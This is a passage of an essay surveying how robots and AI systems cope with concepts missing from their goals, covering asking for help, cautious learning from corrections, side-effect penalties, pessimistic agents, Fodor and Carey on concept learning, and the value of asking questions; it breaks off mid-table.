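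The fifth option therefore helps only if the language model gives it enough probability. That probability doesn't always reflect how likely it is that something is missing. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, was biased towards the last two options on the list.

The 85% guarantee is also an average over scenarios like those used for calibration. If 2% of a robot's tasks depend on a concept it lacks, it could fail every one of them and still meet the target. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a successor, trains the language model for this kind of calibration. It still poses planning as multiple-choice questions and needs practice scenarios with known correct plans.

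If the robot asks whether to take the coffee to the desk or the kitchen table, the owner may say "the desk" without learning that the cup will pass over her laptop. In the off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth, but here the owner can't know that without knowing the path. A robot that can't describe the danger should at least show her the movement it plans to make.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) comes closer to this. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. One model describes the outcomes in words, and another compares the descriptions with the instruction. The list of options again includes "none of the above". If only one movement passes the calibrated threshold, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to correct its movement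 by remote control and trains on the correction.

To reduce overconfidence, the second model first lists what the person might mean. In one example, someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, but all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that considers that the person might be left-handed gives some probability to "none of the above", whereas one that just compares the movements tends to pick the right-hand hole. When the robot sorted cups into bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the movement on average, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in.

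These robots had trouble with a skill or an ambiguous instruction, and nobody tested them on a missing concept. The method could still help with the coffee if the description included the cup's path over a laptop. If the description covered only the cup's final place on the desk, the comparison would not reveal the problem.

### When people can't take the decision

Handing a decision back assumes that somebody is available to make it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion.

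SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes during a power outage. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that the outage also disrupted cellular networks, and that robotaxis that lose contact with remote staff are a danger in an emergency.

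Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights, so they weren't missing a concept. But robots that run the same software share the same gaps, and a change in the world could make thousands of them ask for help at once. The average rate of requests is a poor guide to whether staff could cope with that. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies how a system should use limited human oversight without trying to infer what people want. That approach suits a robot that can't represent what people want, but the robot still needs some way to recognize the cases that matter.

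The person may also know less than the robot. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. The coffee robot's owner knows about the laptop, but she may not know which routes will keep the cup level. The robot could let her choose the route and still refuse to tilt a full cup. It should be slower to overrule her on anything its features may not capture, because its estimate of her judgement is unreliable there.

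Stopping can do harm too. In the first off-switch example, switching off was worth 0. Suppose it is worth −15 because the robot is blocking an ambulance. Waiting for an informed verdict is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0, only 2 more than acting. If the delay does more than 2 units of harm, the robot should act.

The harm also depends on where the robot stops. During the outage, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which at least got them out of the traffic lanes. The coffee robot could retrace its path and put the cup back where it started. But if its owner pushed the arm when the cup was almost past the keyboard, going back would take the coffee over the laptop again, and the robot couldn't tell. Handing back the decision before picking up the cup would be safer, but the owner wouldn't have pushed the arm by then.

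## The case for continuing cautiously

When nobody is free to take over the decision, or stopping would also do harm, a robot can carry on with the delivery and try to limit the damage that its missing concept could do. It can be cautious about what it learns, by not changing its goal in response to a push it can't explain, and about how it acts, by avoiding movements that might do harm it knows nothing about. Keeping its goal preserves what the owner has already taught it, but the robot can protect the laptop only by being careful about how it moves.

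### Learning less from a push the robot can't explain

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a robot learning the wrong lesson from such a push. A person pushes the robot's arm away from her body, which also happens to bring the cup nearer the table. The robot has no feature for distance to people, so it infers that she wants the cup lower.

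In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues take the usual rule for learning from a push and multiply each change in weight by q, the probability that the robot's features explain the push:

new weight = old weight − α × q × (feature on corrected path − feature on original path)

Suppose the step size α is 0.1 and the push lowers the height feature from 10 to 6. The usual rule raises the weight on height by 0.4, while the cautious rule with q = 0.1 raises it by only 0.04. The two rules are the same when q = 1, and the cautious rule leaves the weights unchanged when q = 0.

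The robot works out q from its estimate of β and the change in the features. The estimate of β is low if the push was an inefficient way to change the known features. The robot also compares the possibility that the person wanted the change in the features with the possibility that it was a random by-product of something else she wanted. This comparison depends on the new weights, which depend on q, so the robot has to solve for q and the weights together numerically.

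Twelve people tested the rule on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature that needed correcting in half the tasks and lacked it in the rest. Each person did every task with both learning rules, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the faulty path and the desired one beforehand, and measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path.

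When the robot lacked the feature, the cautious rule led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584). So caution seems to have done little harm in that case, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small effect.

Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046), based on questions such as whether they had to undo their own corrections. But they didn't report that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.348) or better understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle will keep holding the cup at the wrong angle.

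Ignoring the push could ruin the laptop. Unless a push changes the robot's plan, its controller returns the arm to the original path as soon as the owner lets go. She can hold the arm aside until the cup is past the keyboard, but she'll have to do it again tomorrow.

### Why pursuing an incomplete goal harder can make things worse

A robot with an incomplete goal may do little harm if it isn't very good at pursuing that goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when better optimization makes a person worse off. In their model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent her from having unlimited amounts of everything. The robot's goal includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps improving those for as long as it can.

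They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal. The robot would then do better by its own measure, so the earlier state couldn't have been final.

That isn't necessarily bad, since the minimum might be perfectly tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm:

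- Changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given standard. Diminishing returns on each attribute can produce this.
- At least one attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the person eventually ends up below any level of welfare one cares to name, whatever method the robot uses to optimize.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and they value the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of the squares to 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with a healthy community but little revenue:

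| State | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Total value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the system | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped and raises the total from 16 to 20, so anyone judging it by its early results would be pleased. It then keeps improving its own score while the total falls below 16.

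The theorems assume that all the attributes compete for the same resources. On an empty table, the coffee robot can take a short path without making its owner worse off, but when a laptop is in the way, it has to trade a shorter path against safety.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies. In one, the robot could hold everything outside its goal constant, so that any gain by its own measure is a real gain. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses up 98 of the 100 units, and the robot does no harm but can't improve on its starting point.

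Alternatively, the person could revise the goal regularly. At the start, extra revenue uses far fewer resources than extra well-being, so a goal that includes only revenue and engagement is fine until all four attributes reach 5, when she should stop the system. Revising regularly works if the system doesn't change things too quickly between revisions and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste them, only switching it off immediately has a guaranteed result.

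The third remedy combines the other two. At each revision, the person lets the robot trade off only the attributes where an exchange would help most, and the robot holds the rest constant. In theory this reaches the best possible state. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it's hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Revising the goal also requires someone to know what it's missing.

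Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for very capable systems with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes. They calculate how much information about a person's preferences such a goal would need to be safe. The goal must identify a safe outcome and many alternatives in case that one is unattainable. For a system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

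They also prove that a suitably limited amount of optimization can do better than a policy that knows nothing about the goal or the world. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and the recommender that stops at 5 is consistent with it. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists for some incomplete goal, but it doesn't help designers find it. The calculation of the information needed assumes that the system can learn nothing about other outcomes from the value of one, or nothing about outcomes outside a group of similar ones. Real preferences are more regular, so the system could need less information.

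### Treating the stated goal as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to make a robot cautious in places its designer didn't think about. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava, because there was none where she tested the robot. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava.

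Their robot treats the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes she chose a function that produced good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produced in testing)

Here β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in testing, so the weight she chose isn't evidence of how she feels about lava. The robot stays uncertain about lava but learns a good deal about grass.

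It then has to act on that uncertainty, and maximizing the average reward isn't enough. Suppose the coffee robot does have a laptop feature, but its designer tested it only on empty tables. It considers three penalties for crossing a laptop equally likely, including a negative one, which would mean that people like having coffee carried over their laptops:

| Possible penalty | Cost of straight path | Cost of detour |
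|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Worst case | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The three possibilities cancel out on average, so a robot that plans for the average case goes over the laptop, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot sample many possible sets of weights and choose the path with the best worst-case result across them.

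They tested this on small simulated maps, with no lava in the training maps and 5% lava in the test maps. With a feature for each type of terrain, the robot avoided the lava. They then replaced these features with 50 raw measurements for each square, which followed a different pattern for each type of terrain. When Alice's reward function used the raw measurements directly, the robot did about as well, even without a feature for lava.

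But the robot did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The program had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. So the robot doesn't need a lava feature, but its measurements still have to differ between lava and safe ground. The coffee robot measures only length and tilt, so planning for the worst case doesn't change what it does.

Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, because otherwise adding a constant to the features can change which action the robot chooses. In the researchers' tests, the best baseline was what the robot would typically have encountered in training. That makes the robot prefer familiar ground, whether the alternative is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold. They expected that the robot would eventually have to use its uncertainty to ask the designer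 questions.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on this work and compares two ways of avoiding risk. In one, the robot plans for the worst of 100 sampled reward functions. In the other, it lowers its reward estimate for each state by a large multiple of the estimate's variance. Both depend on disagreement between the sampled functions, so neither helps if all of them leave out the same thing.

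### Penalties for side effects

A robot might protect the laptop, even without knowing that laptops are valuable, if it tried to change little about the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalizing a robot for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. A state's reachability falls with the number of steps the robot needs to get there. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73, and a state the robot can never get back to has a reachability of 0. The penalty is larger for ruining a laptop than for moving a chair, because the robot can move the chair back but can't repair the laptop.

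Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, is more general. Designers give the robot a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. Before acting, it estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals after the action and how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference, and it counts gains in ability as well as losses:

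score = reward − strictness × (total change in ability / total ability after doing nothing)

This could protect the laptop. Suppose each path is a single action and a delivery is worth 2 minus the path's length, so the straight path is worth 1.0 and the detour 0.7. The robot also has two extra goals, fetching a book and typing a message, and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. If the cup is so full that carrying it across the keyboard is certain to ruin the laptop, the typing score will drop to 2. The penalty for the straight path is then strictness × 8/20, while the detour has none. The robot will prefer the detour if the strictness is above 0.75, even though nobody told it to keep coffee away from laptops.

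Designers can't choose extra goals to suit a danger they haven't thought of, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests they may not have to. In simple simulated environments, robots avoided side effects and still earned reward on their main task, even when the researchers picked the extra goals at random. An action that greatly changes a robot's ability to pursue many different goals has a fair chance of also affecting something people care about.

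The strictness is still hard to set, since a robot with too little will do damage and one with too much won't do anything. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it as the system runs:

new strictness = old strictness + step size × (harm − target rate)

Here harm is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With a target rate of 5% and a step size of 0.1, each harmful action raises the strictness by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions undo the effect of one harmful action. The method also replaces the extra goals with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller AI models. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the rate of harm came close to the target.

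This solves a real problem, but the robot becomes stricter only if somebody or something recognizes the harm. If the owner finds a dead laptop in the evening and doesn't connect it with the coffee, the robot will count the delivery as harmless and become slightly less careful. Even with perfect feedback, the method only limits how often harm occurs, and even one ruined laptop may be unacceptable.

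### Being pessimistic about what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids certain disasters even if nobody can say what they are. The agent considers a huge range of models of the world and tracks how probable each one is. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then follows the plan whose worst case across those models is best. It hands the choice to a mentor, such as a person, if even its best plan might get no reward, and sometimes if it thinks the mentor could do much better.

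Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an unprecedented event. For any event that has never happened, such as a spill on a keyboard, one of the agent's models matches the true one except that all reward stops forever after a spill. Nothing the agent has observed can count against this model, because there has never been a spill. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, any plan that causes a spill has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor.

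How pessimistic the agent needs to be depends on the probability it initially gave to a version of the true model with no reward after a spill. Suppose it gave the true model 10% and this version 0.1%. To be at least 99% sure that the agent never causes the first spill, the proof requires the agent's set of models to cover 99.999% of its belief. The guarantee also ends once there has been a spill, even if the mentor caused it.

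Cohen and Hutter also prove that the pessimistic agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero, so pessimism doesn't make it useless. In one simple example, it does better than a mentor who picks actions by tossing a coin. The main drawback is that the agent needs far too much computation to build, except with a very simple set of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

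The designers don't have to describe the disaster, but some program in the allowed class must be able to detect it from the agent's past observations and actions. A program might recognize a cup over a keyboard from the robot's camera images, but no program could do so if the robot recorded only length and tilt.

### Harm the robot can't represent

The main objection to all these cautious methods is that a robot can't avoid a change it can't register. If the robot's description of the world leaves out the laptop, a wet keyboard and a dry one are the same state. Wetting the keyboard then leaves every state as reachable as before and doesn't change the robot's estimates of its other abilities, so a penalty on side effects is zero, however strict the designers make it.

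Supporters can reply that a concept missing from a robot's goal may still be present in its model of the world. The robot that could type a message had no instruction to protect the laptop, but it could predict that spilled coffee would stop it from typing. I think this is a good answer for robots with detailed models of the world but incomplete lists of features. Such robots may become common as general-purpose models do more of the work.

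The reply only partly works for the coffee robot. The robot's collision avoidance system registers the laptop as an obstacle with a shape and a position. A side-effect penalty based on that information could stop the robot from knocking the laptop off the table, even though nobody had listed that as a harm either. But a laptop full of coffee has the same shape and position as a dry one, so the penalty would miss the spill.

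Preserving options also fails when the harm doesn't reduce them. If the robot swings a hot drink close to its owner's face, it may frighten her without making any state harder to reach. These methods also count only the robot's own options. A robot that can't type loses no options when the keyboard stops working, although its owner may lose a week's work.

Small risks are a problem even when the robot represents everything it needs. In the typing example, if crossing the keyboard had a 1% chance of ruining it, the expected loss of ability would fall from 8 to 0.08, and the robot would take the detour only if the strictness exceeded 75. At that strictness, it would refuse to deliver coffee at all if putting a cup on the desk changed its other abilities by a total of 0.2.

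Some precautions don't require the robot to know what might go wrong. It can carry a half-full cup, use a lid, or move slowly after a push it couldn't explain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about revising a robot's goal holds only if the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react, and moving slowly helps meet that condition. It also gives the owner time to push the arm again or say what is wrong. But it keeps the cup above the keyboard for longer, so it helps only if she is watching.

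## Whether a system can learn a concept it cannot yet represent

Suppose the owner is watching, pushes the arm aside and tells the robot to keep coffee away from her laptop. A robot that can compute only length and tilt can't use her answer. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about a general version of this problem, which is whether any learner can acquire a concept that it has no way to express.

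### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that no learner can. His argument has three premises:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can represent that hypothesis.
3. The correct hypothesis has to contain the concept itself, or other concepts that add up to it.

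If all three are true, a learner can only learn concepts that it could already express. For example, someone might guess which cards belong to a group while an experimenter marks each guess right or wrong. If the rule is "green or triangular", she succeeds when she comes to believe that the group consists of the green or triangular cards. But she must have been able to think "green or triangular" before she could test it, so she has only learned which available concept the experimenter had in mind.

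In 1975 Fodor accepted that people can build complex concepts from simpler ones. But he thought few everyday words have definitions in simpler terms, so most of the concepts behind them would have to be innate. Many readers took this as a sign that one of his premises was false, since it's hard to believe that anyone is born with the concept of a carburettor. In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor went further and argued that nobody learns complex concepts either. He accepted that experience can cause people to have new concepts, but denied that this counts as learning.

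The coffee robot fits the premises closely, because the only hypotheses it can test are pairs of weights on length and tilt. A hypothesis about laptops starts with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it, since zero times anything is zero.

### Susan Carey's reply

The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Her best-known example is how children learn to count. Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers from one to ten, but when asked for three toys, they hand over a random handful. Over the next year or more, they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three", often months apart. After that, they can fairly suddenly count out larger sets too.

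Carey proposes that the number words begin as placeholders. At first the child knows only their order, as she might know a nonsense rhyme. She can also keep track of very small sets by holding each object in mind, and she links the first few words to sets of those sizes. She then notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object, and applies this to the rest of the list. "Seven" now has a meaning that neither the list nor her memory for small sets could express alone. If Carey is right, the first premise is false, because the child had the word and its place in the list before she could state any hypothesis about what it meant.

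Critics have attacked the step where the child extends the pattern. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap*, pointed out that the child's evidence also fits a number system that starts again after a certain point, as the days of the week do. Nothing in the first few number words rules this out, so the idea that numbers keep going must come from somewhere else. Carey's defenders can answer that all learning from examples leaves such alternatives open.

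Children may also reach the insight later than Carey's account suggests. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) found that many children who could count out sets correctly still didn't know that adding one object to a set takes you to the next number word.

Fodor's defenders, such as the philosopher Georges Rey, object that the analogy is itself a hypothesis. A child who notices that the next word means one more object must already be able to represent "next" and "one more", so on their view she has only combined existing concepts.

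This objection seems right about what the child could in principle express. But Carey can accept that the child had the materials to build the concept of seven and still insist that the child couldn't think about seven until she had put them together. For a robot, too, the useful question is what materials it has.

### Three depths of lack

A robot may lack a concept because it has no name for the concept, hasn't built it yet, or has nothing to build it from.

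| What the robot lacks | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A name | It already computes how close the cup is to the laptop but doesn't know the word "laptop" | One answer from the owner |
| A feature it could build | It records the positions of its hand and the laptop but doesn't compute the distance between them | Examples, or a short program |
| The inputs, or the ability to use them | It records only length and tilt, or it has camera images but can't learn the feature from the few examples one person can give | A new sensor or new training |

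The robot that learned a laptop feature from feature traces was in the middle row. Its network received positions, which were enough to compute the feature its owner wanted. Fodor's argument still applies in a sense, because the designers fixed the functions the network could compute when they fixed its size and inputs. Closeness to the laptop was already one of those functions, and the traces only selected it. But the lesson was enough for the owner, because it added a term for laptops to the robot's reward function, which had none before.

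The third row is the case where Fodor's conclusion matters in practice. A robot that records only length and tilt can't distinguish between the detour and the curved path over the laptop, no matter how much its owner teaches it.

The robot can check this by comparing what it recorded in two situations that its owner judges differently. If the recordings are identical, it needs another sensor, and more questions about the same inputs would waste her time. If they differ but the robot still can't learn the distinction, it may need more examples or a better learning method.

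### Learning a word in conversation

Several systems learn the meanings of words by talking to people, mostly at the two shallower depths. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that fetches and moves objects around an office. When it hears an unfamiliar word that seems to describe an object, it tells the person the word is new to it and asks whether the word refers to a property such as colour, shape or weight. If so, it suggests known words with similar meanings, one at a time. The robot learned this way that "tall" could share its existing concept for "long", so only a name was missing.

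If none of the suggestions fits, the robot creates a new concept and asks about objects nearby. In a demonstration, an experimenter asked it to move a rattling container from a lounge to Bob's office. The robot asked whether "rattling" meant the same as "empty", and the experimenter said no. It then asked for examples of objects that were "rattling" and objects that weren't. The experimenter picked up a small jar of pills, a water bottle that didn't rattle and a container half full of beans. The robot then went to the lounge and picked out a rattling container.

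The system could learn new words because a robot had already grasped, lifted, lowered, dropped, pressed and pushed all 32 objects in the study while recording sound and force. For each new word, the system trains a set of classifiers on these recordings and gives more weight to the ones that work best. "Yellow" depends mostly on the camera, and "rattling" on the sound of a dropped object. A robot with only a camera could have asked the same questions and looked at the same objects without learning much about rattling.

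Thomason and colleagues also tested a simulated version with online workers, who gave it commands and answered its questions. After the system acquired 25 new concepts in training, people rated it more usable on all three kinds of task (for deliveries, 3.87 out of 7, up from 3.20). The new concepts may not explain the higher ratings, because the trained system had also become better at parsing sentences, and a version that had learned only the concepts wasn't rated significantly higher than the original. Neither trained version asked significantly fewer questions, but few workers completed the tasks correctly (9.5% for moving an object between rooms), so the test could easily have missed an improvement.

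### Learning "gently" from a correction

People often correct a robot without explaining themselves fully. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) describes a robot that wipes tables. It should wipe away marker quickly and firmly, but almonds slowly and gently so they don't fly everywhere. The robot can measure speed and force, but doesn't know which range of force counts as "gently".

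The test used an abstract version of the task, with coloured shapes in place of almonds and marker and a simulated teacher who is always right. When the teacher says "no, do it gently", the agent can infer that its last action was not gentle. When the teacher says "yes", the agent can use the action as a positive example of any manner it's fairly sure the situation required.

A short correction leaves out which property of the object matters. If the teacher says "no, do it quickly" about a red square, the rule might cover red things, squares or only red squares. The agent keeps a count of evidence for and against each rule:

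belief in a rule = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

Suppose each rule starts with one count for it and one against, which gives a belief of 50%. The correction adds one count in favour of each of the three rules, which raises each belief to 67%. If the agent then acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", the rule about red things falls back to 50%, while the other two stay at 67%. When the agent isn't sure that an object is red, it adds less than a full count.

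The table shows the average number of mistakes in 100 situations:

| Agent | Half the corrections leave out the reason | All corrections give the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 31 | 16 |
| Learns only whether it was right or wrong | 16 | 10 |
| Ignores what a correction implies about the last action | 22 | 10 |
| Doesn't learn from "yes" | 13 | 7 |
| Uses everything | 11 | 5 |

The words in a correction are useful even when the teacher leaves out the reason, but Appelgren and Lascarides gave their agent a lot of help. From the start, the agent already had "gently" linked to force and "quickly" to speed, so it only had to find the right range on a scale it could already measure. They also made sure the teacher mentioned every relevant colour in full at some point, because otherwise the agent could never have learned the rule. A word like "considerately", which might involve speed,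 noise and distance from people at once, would be much harder to learn.

### Learning from general statements

A person can also explain a new concept by relating it to others. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, tested an agent that learns to tell toy trucks apart. At first the agent doesn't know any truck types and recognises their parts imperfectly. If it calls a missile truck a dump truck, the teacher corrects it and may add that missile trucks have rocket launchers and dump trucks have dumpers.

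When the teacher uses an unknown word, the agent stores it as a concept with no examples. It can then link the word to others through general statements and collect examples later. This is close to what Carey means by a placeholder, although Park and colleagues weren't testing her theory. The agent still needs a camera and a way to compare images before any of these words can refer to something it sees.

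The researchers compared three ways of teaching an agent over 120 examples. One agent learned only from corrected labels, another also received general statements, and a third received both and could explain its mistakes. If the third agent said it had relied on a part it took for a dumper, the teacher could tell it that the part wasn't a dumper.

With four types of truck that differed only in their loads, general statements reduced mistakes, and explanations reduced them further. With five types that also differed in their cabins, an agent that started out poor at recognising parts did worse with general statements alone than with only labels. Park and colleagues suggest this was because the two kinds of cabin looked alike. With explanations, the agent did slightly better than with only labels. General statements alone did help when the agent started out better at recognising parts.

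Learning a concept from its relations to other concepts is less reliable when the system can't recognise those other concepts well. "Keep drinks away from electronics" is a good instruction for a robot that can recognise electronics, but if the robot often mistakes a chopping board for a tablet, the instruction may cause more trouble than showing it which objects to avoid.

### Giving a language model a new word

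A language model already has many words and concepts, so it might need only a name for the concept a person intends. Hewitt and colleagues proposed teaching models new words for things that are awkward to say in existing ones. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method, neologism learning, adds a word to the vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, using examples of responses that fit the intended meaning and responses that don't. The rest of the model doesn't change, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

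In one test, researchers asked an early version of Google's Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing, with each number equally likely, finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% even after 100 tries. Using a new word trained to elicit varied responses raised its chances substantially.

Fodor could reasonably say that the model learned nothing new here. Because only the embedding changes, the frozen network must already be able to produce whatever the word brings out. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* supports this view. The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers, in a small Gemma model. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then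 questioned the model about each word and had a second model turn the answers into an ordinary instruction. Used in place of the words, these instructions closed 83% of the gap. Most of these concepts could therefore be expressed in words the model already knew.

Training a word took 2,100 examples per concept, far more than a user will provide. Explaining five of the concepts with ten examples in the prompt closed only 46% of the gap for the small Gemma model, compared with 101% for training the words. With the same prompts, the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro closed 96% and 86% of the gap, but both closed only about 40% for a word that meant deliberately wrong answers.

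A more unusual concept was harder to convey with examples. The researchers wanted Gemma to give answers that a stronger model would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. With five examples in the prompt, 28% of its answers met this standard, compared with 67% when they trained a word for the concept. People have no everyday word for this property and can't easily see it in a handful of examples. Gemma may have been able to express the concept but needed training to find it.

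### Using an explained concept in new cases

Someone who explains a concept to an assistant wants it to apply the concept to cases the explanation didn't mention. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used pictures to test whether models can do this. They gave made-up names to 90 things, including ordinary objects, hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and objects that resemble nothing real. They showed five models a picture of each thing with its name, then increasingly altered versions of the picture.

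The models readily used the new names for unfamiliar objects but often kept using the usual names for familiar ones, such as chairs. They also stretched the new names further than people did. After the researchers had removed parts or distorted the shape ten times, people's average agreement that the name still applied was below 3 out of 7, while most models gave ratings between 4 and 6. Some of this may be a general tendency to agree, since one small model gave a 6 in 30% of cases even when shown pairs of completely different objects. None of the five models was among the strongest available, so newer ones may do better. In a home, a robot that made these errors might detour around anything vaguely shaped like a laptop, or ignore an owner who uses a familiar word in her own way.

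Models often fail to learn from longer explanations. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge found only in the prompt, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an imaginary drone service. Without this material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to work out a pattern from data or reason inside a simulated environment.

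In one task, a user wanted an urgent drone delivery and told Gemini 3 Pro to skip the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. The model correctly refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, even though the relevant error code appeared in the model's reasoning.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such near misses are common in its tests. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and the average task has more than 16. GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. In about three quarters of the tasks it failed by a single criterion, the miss involved a local rule, such as a required label or step, rather than a fact. Nearly all these rules were in the material, but a reader could have guessed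 only 23% of them from the user's request.

When the researchers asked the model to list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of the rules in the criteria. Its success rate rose to 28.1% when it wrote such a list, answered, checked the answer against the list and fixed any violations. Lists from other tasks made its answers worse than having no list, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computing didn't help, so the improvement came from having the right rules. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well need less prompting.

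An owner who tells her robot on Monday that drinks must stay away from electronics probably won't repeat the rule when she asks for soup on Friday. Before the robot picks up the bowl, it should list the rules she has given it and check its planned path against them.

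## Whether a question is worth its cost

A robot that can learn about laptops from its owner still has to decide whether to interrupt her. Decision theorists weigh a question against its cost by using the value of information, which is the expected gain from knowing an answer before acting:

value of information = lowest expected cost without the answer − average lowest expected cost with the answer

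The question is worth asking if this value is greater than the cost of asking it.

### One invented case

Every number in this example is invented. A robot is about to deliver coffee, and there is a 10% chance that the delivery depends on a concept it lacks. If it does, carrying on as planned will do harm that costs 100, so carrying on costs 10 on average. The robot could instead:

- ask a question, which costs 2 and prevents the harm 80% of the time
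- ask for a demonstration, which costs 5 and prevents the harm 90% of the time
- continue cautiously, with a half-full cup and at low speed, which costs 3 and removes 60% of the harm
- stop, which costs 8 because the owner has to fetch her own coffee, and removes all of the harm

The total for asking is 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. The table gives the totals for this case and for four variations that each change one thing.

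| Response | Original case | Owner can name the feature only 20% of the time | Harm costs 1,000 | Harm costs 10 | Nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 10 | 100 | **1** | 10 |
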